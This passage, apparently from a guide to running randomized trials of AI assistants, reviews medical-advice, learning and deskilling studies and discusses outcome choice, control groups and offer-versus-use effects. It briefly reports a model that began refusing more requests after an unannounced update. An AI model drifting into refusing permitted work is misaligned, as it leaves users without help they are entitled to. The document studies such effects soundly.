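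It can also be hard to tell whether a bad answer comes from gaps in the model's knowledge or from missing information. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) examines this problem using 171 questions that people asked during a 14-step procedure. The researchers gave the model the complete procedure, so they could distinguish gaps in its knowledge of the steps from failures that occurred because nobody had established the patient's situation.

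### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial led from the University of Oxford that measured enough of these steps to serve as a worked example. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024, in proportions similar to the national population.

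Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Others described gallstones, pneumonia or a common cold without naming the condition. Participants had to say which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

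Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, each listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants got credit if they named at least one condition on the combined list. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

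The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to get AI-alone scores.

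| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the assistants' users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), so the average benefit on this outcome was negative. Odds are successes divided by failures. If a third of the assistants' users had succeeded, for example, their odds would be 0.5, the control group's would be 0.88, and about 47 per cent of the control group would have succeeded. On the choice of service, no assistant's users differed significantly from the control group.

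The assistants' benefit is the difference between the assisted score and the control group's score. The gap between the AI-alone score and the assisted score shows how much a better exchange might add. If only 5 per cent of the control group had named a relevant condition, the benefit could have been nearly 30 percentage points with the same gap. In this trial the alternative to the assistants was a good one, since the NHS website is free and written for the public.

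The trial gives another reason to distrust ratings. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at identifying conditions and no better at choosing a service.

### Where GPT-4o's users lost the right condition

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which gives a measurement between the model's knowledge and the user's final answer.

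| GPT-4o | Responses with a relevant condition | Share kept from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | |
| Assistant mentioned it in conversation | 65.7% | 69% |
| Participant named it in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 53% |

Performance with GPT-4o fell by 29 percentage points between when the model had the full scenario and when it talked to a person, and by at least 31 more points between the conversation and the final answer.

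The 53 per cent is approximate. The 34.5 per cent is an upper limit for all three models' users, so the figure for GPT-4o may be lower. The 65.7 per cent has a margin of error of 6.2 points. The calculation assumes that everyone who named a relevant condition had seen it in the conversation, but some may have known it already or found it elsewhere. If 5 of the 34.5 points came from such people, users kept only 29.5 of the 65.7 points, or 45 per cent. An exact figure requires matching each final answer to its conversation, which other researchers could do because the trial's data are public.

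To understand the losses, the researchers read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the assistant asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

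The assistants also made mistakes. In two conversations, they began with correct suggestions and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One assistant recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

Sometimes the fault is hard to assign. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign of such bleeding. The first user left out a decisive fact, but the assistant's answer was still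 bad given the facts it had, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis. Cases like this are why the expert in the step-by-step method judges each answer twice.

The best evidence of loss after the conversation is precision, the share of named conditions that were on the doctors' list. The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking at random from the assistants' suggestions would have given about 34 per cent, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. Participants had little basis for judging the suggestions, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

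Some of this loss may come from the scoring. A list counted as correct if it contained one match, which favored longer lists, and participants named fewer conditions than the assistants did. The trial also did not ask participants to explain the advice in their own words, so its results don't show how much of the drop after the conversation came from participants misunderstanding the answer, picking the wrong part of it, or understanding it but writing down too little.

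The losses look different for the choice of service, because the model itself was often wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly in only 64.7 per cent of cases when it had all the facts, so even users who described their symptoms perfectly would have received wrong advice about a third of the time. Its users' accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's.

### What the Oxford trial leaves open

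The participants were not ill. They read their symptoms on a screen, which may have made it harder to tell which ones mattered than if they had felt them. But real patients may be frightened or in too much pain to type carefully. People also use assistants for more than a single decision. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients with real health conditions through four weeks of diary entries, and found that they used language models to prepare for talking to clinicians, make sense of medical terms, weigh decisions and find emotional support.

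Participants in the trial also did not have to act on their choice of service. Usage records can get a little closer to that step. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, from January to August 2025. The records include the level of care the tool recommended and the care users said they would seek, so researchers can see where the two differ. Surveys can ask about past behaviour instead. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that 30 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information followed the advice, while 12 checked it against another source. The sample is small and the answers rely on memory, and they do not show whether the advice was worth following.

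All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones have long since outperformed them. A better model could give fewer wrong suggestions and ask about symptoms the user left out, which would reduce the losses on both sides of the conversation. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores would lead to better results for users, and in their data neither a benchmark nor simulated patients predicted how well people did.

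More recent trials cover other parts of the exchange. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The assistant asks about their situation, explains what to expect, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The control group used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The analysis covers 802 US adults who were preparing for their own appointments and used one of the two between November 2025 and May 2026.

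In the survey after the conversation, 81.4 per cent of responses from people with the preparation assistant expressed confidence in knowing what to ask, compared with 67.1 per cent in the control group. This suggests that an assistant can help with the step of knowing what to ask, which participants in the Oxford trial skipped because they were given their questions. But this confidence was self-reported, and participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Both groups had an AI system, so the study cannot show the benefit over having none. A follow-up survey two weeks later collected reports on whether people had used the suggested topics at their visit, but for only 95 of the 866 conversations.

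Google also tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the preset safety reasons, but the study had no comparison group.

The Oxford results are averages over the whole sample, so they do not show which users lost most. Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education, English fluency, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models, and their supplement tests whether these variables confound the results. Such a test can show whether differences in the makeup of the groups distorted the average effect, but it does not show whether the benefit varied with education or fluency.

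### Whether assistants ask before they advise

The nine users in the sampled Oxford conversations who never fully described their symptoms might have done so if the assistant had asked. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026) examined 12 conversations from the trial in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, looking for the communication skills expected of doctors, and found that the assistants rarely asked targeted questions. In one conversation, a user who had had abdominal pain for months asked how urgent it was, and the assistant replied twice that it could not find the information. The researchers had picked the longest conversations, which may have more problems than usual.

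Doctors see it as their job to ask patients the right questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Their paper is about the "preformulation gap", the difference between a patient's vague or misleading first message and a description that a clinician could use. Most medical tests of AI start after someone has already turned the first message into a usable description.

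The researchers wrote four cases that open with a harmless-sounding or incomplete message and become more worrying. In one, the patient types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". The next three messages show that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection, is breathing strangely and plans to go to sleep. The patient may have ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Another patient, who thinks they have pulled a muscle, has a swollen calf after a long journey and may have a blood clot.

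On 28 July 2026 the researchers ran the cases on three models, OpenAI's chat-latest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model handled every case once without special instructions and once with an instruction to do four things in order:

1. Ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem is.
2. Say plainly whether anything the patient plans to do is unsafe.
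3. Recommend the right level of care.
4. Write a short summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

This produced 24 conversations, 12 in each condition.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
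| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Assistant corrected an unsafe plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation contained a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

All three models had the relevant medical knowledge, and their replies identified the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin or the swollen calf. Their replies also included questions from the start when the patient wrote "chest hurt", which sounds alarming. The problem arose when the opening message sounded harmless, because a patient might read the advice about bland food and close the chat before mentioning the detail that revealed the danger.

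In these scripts, the patient reveals the decisive facts whatever the assistant does. Hua and colleagues therefore ran 12 more conversations on the vomiting and calf cases, in which a simulated patient gave medical information only in answer to questions. The long car journey came up in all six calf conversations. In the vomiting conversations, diabetes came up before the patient's scripted mention of insulin in one of the three without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The instructed assistants asked questions first in the vomiting case but missed the most important one. A score for supplying the facts should therefore record whether the decisive fact came up, because counting questions would have given these assistants full marks.

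Four cases with one run per model and condition can show that a failure happens, but not how often. The researchers scored the conversations themselves, without independent, blinded raters, and did not test how a nurse would have handled the same messages. They note that the assistants' final advice was usually cautious, so the results do not mean that assistants usually miss emergencies. No real patients took part, so the study cannot show how many people would have stopped reading after the first reply.

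### Which repairs belong to the assistant and which to the user

We can reasonably expect users to answer a question about diabetes, but not to know that diabetes matters when the problem looks like food poisoning, so the assistant is mainly responsible for asking about decisive facts. Users can also help by saying when a problem started and how bad it is, and by asking open questions. Several people in the Oxford trial instead asked questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the assistant towards one explanation. Another deliberately held back information to test the assistant's suggestions, which is a reasonable way to check an adviser but can lead to bad advice.

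An assistant also has to ask questions in a way that people notice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied people using Google prototypes for their own health questions. Nearly everyone in the first round of interviews answered the assistant's questions. In the second round, where replies were longer and sometimes had questions in the middle, only one of ten people did. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column and left the questions in the main conversation.

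A study of 130 people compared this version with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ordinary model's first reply contained no question in 90.1 per cent of conversations, compared with 4.2 per cent for the redesigned assistant. Participants found the redesigned assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use in future. The study did not test whether they reached better decisions, and because the assistant and the layout changed together, their effects cannot be separated.

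The assistant is responsible for fixing errors in its answers. It is also responsible for much of the difficulty users have in picking the right part, since it decides how many suggestions to give and in what order. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice for the public, gives the example of a person who writes only that they feel dizzy. The assistant's reply contains relevant medical information but leaves the needed clarifying questions to the very end, which a dizzy person may not reach. A shorter reply with one clear next step would require less reading and judgement from the user, though users can still ask which possibility is most likely and what they should do today.

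Acting on an answer depends on the user and on things that neither the user nor the assistant controls, such as a clinic's opening hours and distance. An assistant can still make acting easier, for instance with the summaries that Hua and colleagues asked for, which save patients from explaining everything again. The researchers recorded only whether a summary was provided. To find out whether summaries help, a study would have to record whether patients take them to the clinic and whether clinicians learn the decisive facts from them.

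## Choosing the outcome and when to measure it

To judge whether a summary for the clinic helped a patient, a researcher could ask what the patient understood, check what the doctor decided, or wait to see whether the patient recovered. Later outcomes usually matter more to the patient, but they cost more to measure and depend more on things other than the assistant.

### From comprehension to health

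| Outcome | Cost | Noise | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the answer | A few minutes of questions | Low, if there are enough questions | Whether the person acts |
| A correct decision | Experts must agree on the right choice | High for one yes-or-no decision, lower over many | Whether the person carries it out |
| Quality and time of finished work | Graders or automatic tests | Graders disagree, and working times vary widely | What the person could do alone next time |
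| Later unassisted performance | A further test, with supervision | Dropouts, and practice in between | The value of help to people who keep the assistant |
| Income or health | Months or years of records | Very high | How the effect came about |

Outcomes such as income can vary so much between people that only a very large trial could detect a small effect. If monthly incomes have a standard deviation of 500 pounds, a trial needs about 10,000 people in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 20 pounds. But measuring income can also reveal harm. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a trial in which business advice from GPT-4 improved results for Kenyan small businesses that were already doing well and worsened them for weaker ones.

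Different outcomes can favour different tools within one study. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a website for a game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and others with a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. They knew they understood it less well and still preferred the agent.

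Everyone then extended their website with only the chatbot to help. The people who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among people whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the tool had affected how good the first website was, but either way the agent users' large early lead had mostly disappeared.

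### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Researchers who cannot wait for a late outcome often use an early measure, called a surrogate outcome, instead. Online platforms do this constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

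Early results don't always predict later ones. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. The platforms' good record is also only limited evidence that early measures will work for testing an assistant. Platforms mostly compare early and late versions of the same measure, such as daily visits, but a test of an assistant may have to use one outcome, such as whether a user understood some advice, to predict a different one, such as whether they won an appeal.

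The standard method uses past data to predict the late outcome from early measures and personal characteristics, then applies that prediction to everyone in the trial. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what this requires. Access to the assistant must be random or equivalent to random. The assistant must affect the late outcome only through the early measures. People with the same early results and characteristics must have the same late outcomes, on average, in the trial as in the past data.

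Better understanding can lead to a better outcome for one group of users but not for another. Suppose an assistant raises the share of drivers who understand how to appeal against a fine from 40 to 80 per cent, both among fluent English speakers and among those with limited English. This helps the fluent drivers a great deal, but the others may still struggle to write the appeal letter.

| | Fluent drivers | Drivers with limited English |
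|---|---|---|
| Win if they understand the procedure | 70% | 30% |
| Win if they do not | 20% | 20% |
| Win without the assistant | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40% | 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24% |
| Win with the assistant | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28% |
| Benefit | 20 points | 4 points |

A researcher who learned the link between understanding and winning appeals from fluent drivers would predict a benefit of 20 points for both groups. Suppose the assistant also leads some drivers with limited English to skip a free advice centre that would have written the letter for them, which lowers the group's success rate by 6 points. Their understanding still rises by 40 points, but their success rate is 2 points lower than without the assistant. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. Estimating the link separately for each group would correct the assumption that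 both benefit equally, given past data on enough people with limited English. It would not predict the reversal, because skipping the advice centre lowers the success rate without changing the early measure, understanding.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 participants put six objects in order from logical clues, first alone, then in a middle phase when most could take a hint for a small penalty, and then alone again. The researchers used each person's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for those who had taken hints, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not.

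The same experiment shows how far practice can distort a before-and-after comparison. All three randomly assigned groups got faster between the first and last phases, by 1.95 objects a minute with no hints available, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap ones. A study of the cheap-hint group alone would have recorded a healthy improvement, although practice without hints seems to have worked better. (The evidence for that difference is weak, as it passed only a lenient statistical test.)

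### After the assistant is gone

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with AI from the change in what they can do without it. These can move in opposite directions. Fan cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48 per cent and lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17 per cent.

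*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal within a quarter of an hour. In the first trial, US adults worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5, a 2025 model, on the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?". They removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. A second trial repeated this with a better design, and a third used reading comprehension.

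| Last three problems, no AI for anyone | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

While they had the assistant, its users solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except for skipping in the second trial.

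The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The second trial screened everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

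Skipping is also an ambiguous measure. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people annoyed at losing the assistant could skip questions without being paid less. Liu and colleagues interpret the skips as lost persistence and worry that this effect could build up over years of use. But a test taken minutes later cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Shen and Tamkin studied people with more reason to learn. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant running GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while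 four of the 26 people in the control group did not.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI, mostly GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this half scored 6.7 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3 per cent. On a second test a week later, they scored 5.1 points above the control group's 49.5 per cent. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the second test, which had ten questions instead of five.

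Some of the gain on the immediate test may be due to cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the effect. Students' self-ratings would not have shown the gain, since the two groups rated their knowledge almost identically after the first session. AI access raised results by only 0.06 standard deviations in the quarter of students with the lowest admission-test scores, compared with 0.40 in the third quarter.

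### Why the results differ

What people asked for partly explains this. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61 per cent of those with access said they mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, against 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. In Shen and Tamkin's recordings, 12 people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code. They fell into three patterns of use, with average quiz scores between 24 and 39 per cent. Another 12 asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves after asking about concepts, and the average scores for their patterns were between 65 and 86 per cent. The two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood had the highest average.

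Contractor and Reyes classified their students' conversations similarly. About half of the AI users worked with the assistant, usually by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. The effects below are in standard deviations, relative to students without access.

| | Essay quality, with AI available | Essay quality a week later, without AI | Test score, same day | Test score a week later |
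|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the assistant | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Had it do the work | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Students who let AI do the writing scored higher on the first essays. A week later that advantage was gone, though none of the week-later estimates in the table is statistically significant. Anyone who graded only the first essays would have concluded that students should let AI do the writing.

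In all three studies, people chose how to use the assistant, and more able or motivated people may choose differently. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who had access to the assistant but never used it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, while the control group, which had no assistant, solved 77 per cent. Access alone is unlikely to have improved the non-users' skill, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

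Experiments that change how people use the assistant give better evidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions. Some of those with an assistant saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they asked for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50 per cent, though it may also have made people try harder in general. In the high-school trial that Fan cites, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable loss on the exam.

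The tests also differed in whether they covered the work that the assistant took over. A student who asks for the answer to a fraction problem misses the practice needed for the next one. Shen and Tamkin's control group ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably explains its lead on questions about errors. At Middlebury, the assistant mostly took over writing. Students with access spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, but the test covered facts and concepts. The Middlebury students also earned lottery tickets for correct answers, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as possible.

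The length of the delay before testing seems to matter less than whether users still have the assistant. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT scored higher on the task than those without it (0.89 against 0.69 out of 1) but remembered less of the content immediately afterwards (0.41 against 0.53). The gap in memory was about the same 48 hours later. More accurate models are unlikely to remove this problem, because the help in Liu and colleagues' trials came with the solutions and the hints in Wu and colleagues' puzzles were always right.

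### When unassisted performance matters

Testing users later without the assistant can understate how much it helped them. A driver who gets one parking fine in ten years has no reason to learn the appeals procedure, so testing her on it a month later would make an assistant that did exactly what she wanted look useless. Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing the task may be enough for projects that people build for fun. Other users will always have the tool. Someone who translates official letters with a phone will have the phone when the next letter comes, so a test without it would not measure how well he can deal with that letter.

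Unassisted performance matters when people will have to manage without the assistant, as in an exam or during an outage, and when later learning builds on the skill, as algebra builds on fractions. It also matters when users have to catch the assistant's mistakes, which is why Shen and Tamkin care about debugging. This last reason is weaker where automatic tests catch the mistakes or where mistakes do little harm. For people who will keep the assistant, a better late measure is how well they do a new task with it when a few of its answers are deliberately wrong, to test whether they still notice.

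Users of one assistant can therefore need different outcomes. For example, students may want to learn, while retired people may want a form filled in. A researcher can compare the two groups fairly by measuring both the finished form and later skill in everyone, and reporting the two results separately. If each person were scored on their own goal instead, a difference between the groups might only mean that one had harder goals.

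Unassisted tests need supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. A cheaper option is to ask a few questions as soon as the task ends. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an Argentine trial that did this and paid participants for good answers.

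### Naming the main outcome in advance

A workable rule has four steps:

1. Write down what users want from the assistant and whether they will have it the next time they face the task.
2. Choose the latest outcome that bears on that goal and that the study can measure in the same way, and precisely enough, in every group.
3. If this outcome comes earlier than the one users care about, look for evidence that links the two in each group. Without such evidence, report only an effect on the early measure.
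4. Before collecting data, publish the measure, the date, whether people will have the assistant, the scoring and the rules for excluding participants. Never exclude people on the basis of anything the assistant could have changed.

For an assistant that helps with parking fines, the main outcome could be whether the fine is listed as cancelled in the council's records three months after the driver received it. Fines that drivers never appealed would count as not cancelled.

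Publishing the choice beforehand matters because a researcher who tests many outcomes will often find an apparent effect by chance. If an assistant has no effect and a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. Testing each outcome at two dates could raise it to 40 per cent. Contractor and Reyes graded the later essays on five qualities. Access significantly improved style and relevance, but not the other three qualities or the overall rating, so a researcher who chose the outcome after seeing the results could have reported either a success or a failure. Shen and Tamkin registered their quiz's marking scheme before they ran the experiment.

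The plan should also set how many times each person is tested, because an early test is practice for a later one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing whether people can judge claims without AI, suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days. It treats a delayed test that follows an earlier one as a different measure from a delayed test alone. Researchers who want both early and late results can randomly assign some participants to take only the late test.

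## Designing a trial that can detect unequal benefit

Once researchers have named the main outcome, a trial can test whether an assistant improves it more for some users than for others. Most trials measure the average benefit and have too few participants to compare groups. For example, a trial of an assistant that helps with parking fines might test whether drivers with limited English benefit as much as drivers who speak it fluently.

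### The steps in order

1. Name the groups or traits that might matter, with a reason for each.
2. Measure them before assigning anybody. A driver who has just struggled with the assistant may rate her own English lower than she would have an hour earlier.
3. Randomise separately within each group, so that half of the fluent drivers and half of those with limited English get the assistant. If researchers simply tossed a coin for each of 40 people, they would get a split of 26 to 14 or worse about 8 per cent of the time.
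4. Choose what the control group gets instead.
5. Fix the model version, its standing instructions and its settings.
6. Log the conversations, and record what the control group used.
7. Analyse the results as planned, with graders who don't know who had the assistant.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind. One described a model that began refusing more requests although its name had not changed. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms stays fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. Researchers should recruit both groups over the same weeks, because if they tested fluent drivers in spring and the others in autumn, an update in between could look like a difference between the groups.

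Some interviewees suggested selecting participants for their skill with AI, or training everyone first. This makes sense for finding out what skilled users can achieve, but it removes part of the inequality that this trial is supposed to measure.

The estimates are simple subtractions of mean outcomes:

benefit in group g = mean(assistant, g) − mean(control, g)

difference in benefit = benefit in group 1 − benefit in group 2

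A regression gives the same answer. Let T be 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the others, let G be 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, and fit

outcome = b₀ + b₁T + b₂G + b₃TG.

Here b₁ is the benefit in group 2 and b₃ is the difference in benefit between the groups. If a reading score replaces G, b₃ is the change in benefit for each extra point. Using the score keeps more of the data than splitting people into good and poor readers.

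Since b₃ does not show why the groups differ, researchers could test the role of language by also randomising whether the assistant answers in the driver's first language.

### What the control group gets

In the earlier example, 70 per cent of fluent drivers and 40 per cent of drivers with limited English won their appeals with the assistant. The estimated benefit differs with each of three possible control groups.

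| Control group has | Fluent drivers win | Drivers with limited English win | Benefit, fluent | Benefit, limited English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30% | 8% | 40 points | 32 points |
| Their usual sources | 50% | 10% | 20 points | 30 points |
| A human adviser who speaks their language | 65% | 55% | 5 points | −15 points |

Fluent drivers gain more from the assistant than drivers with limited English do when the control group has no help, but less when the control group has its usual sources. This is because official websites and well-informed friends already help fluent drivers a lot, while drivers with limited English have few sources they can use. An adviser helps drivers with limited English so much that the assistant is a poor replacement for one.

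The control should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A council that wants to add an assistant to its website needs to compare it with the sources people usually use. A council that might close its advice centre needs to compare the assistant with an adviser, because the closure would do the most harm to the group that gains most from adding the assistant. A comparison with no help mainly shows what the assistant can do on its own, since few real users have no help at all.

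*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled. This separates the effect of the AI from the effect of a better layout, but it doesn't show whether people would do better with the assistant than with the website they use now.

Control groups' usual sources of help also change over time. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before the coding assistant Copilot. As search engines and word processors add AI features, control groups get more help, and the measured benefit of an unchanged assistant shrinks.

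### Being offered an assistant and using it

Some people who are offered an assistant never open it. Comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone in the control group gives the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Researchers can then estimate the effect of use:

effect of use = effect of offer ÷ (share using it when offered − share using it in the control group)

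This is the average effect on people who use the assistant only if they are offered it. The formula is valid only if the offer changes outcomes solely through use and doesn't discourage anyone from using the assistant.

The effect of offering the assistant and the effect of using it can favour different groups. Suppose 90 per cent of fluent drivers use the assistant when offered it and gain 10 percentage points from it, while 30 per cent of drivers with limited English use it and gain 20 points. If nobody in the control group uses it, the effect of the offer is 9 points for fluent drivers and 6 for drivers with limited English. The council might then do more good by persuading more drivers with limited English to try the assistant than by improving its answers. But the 30 per cent who tried it may be the most confident, and the rest might gain less. Dividing the 6-point effect by 0.3 to estimate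 the 20-point gain also more than triples the standard error.

*Principles and Guidelines* makes the effect of being offered the assistant the main analysis and the effect of using it a check. Its example of compliance is using the assigned tool for more than 80 per cent of tasks, which is too strict for the formula above. Someone who used the assistant for half of the tasks would count as a non-user even though the assistant affected their results, so the estimated effect of use would usually be too large.

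*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) applies the same division to following advice. Suppose that seeing a tool's recommendation raises the share of yes-or-no decisions that agree with it by 20 percentage points, and the share that are correct by 8. Dividing 8 by 20 gives 0.4, so 70 per cent of the changed decisions were improvements and 30 per cent were new mistakes. The calculation assumes that seeing the recommendation never makes anyone switch away from it. Repeating the calculation for each group could show whether a group gains little because it ignores the advice or because it follows wrong advice.

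Control participants who use AI anyway can create a false difference between groups. Suppose using an assistant raises everyone's score by 10 points, and everyone who is offered it uses it. If 40 per cent of practised AI users in the control group also use an assistant, against 10 per cent of beginners, the measured benefit is 6 points for practised users and 9 for beginners. Beginners appear to gain more, although both groups gain the same from use. Dividing each group's measured benefit by the difference in usage rates between its treatment and control participants (0.6 for practised users and 0.9 for beginners) recovers the 10 points, provided the researchers know who used AI.

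The practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the two groups apart and offering amnesty afterwards to people who admit breaking the rules. Some also remove rule-breakers from the analysis. This is risky if the rule-breakers are the most skilled AI users, because the control group loses them while the assistant group keeps similarly skilled people. Paying participants for good results makes the task more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

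### How many people the trial needs

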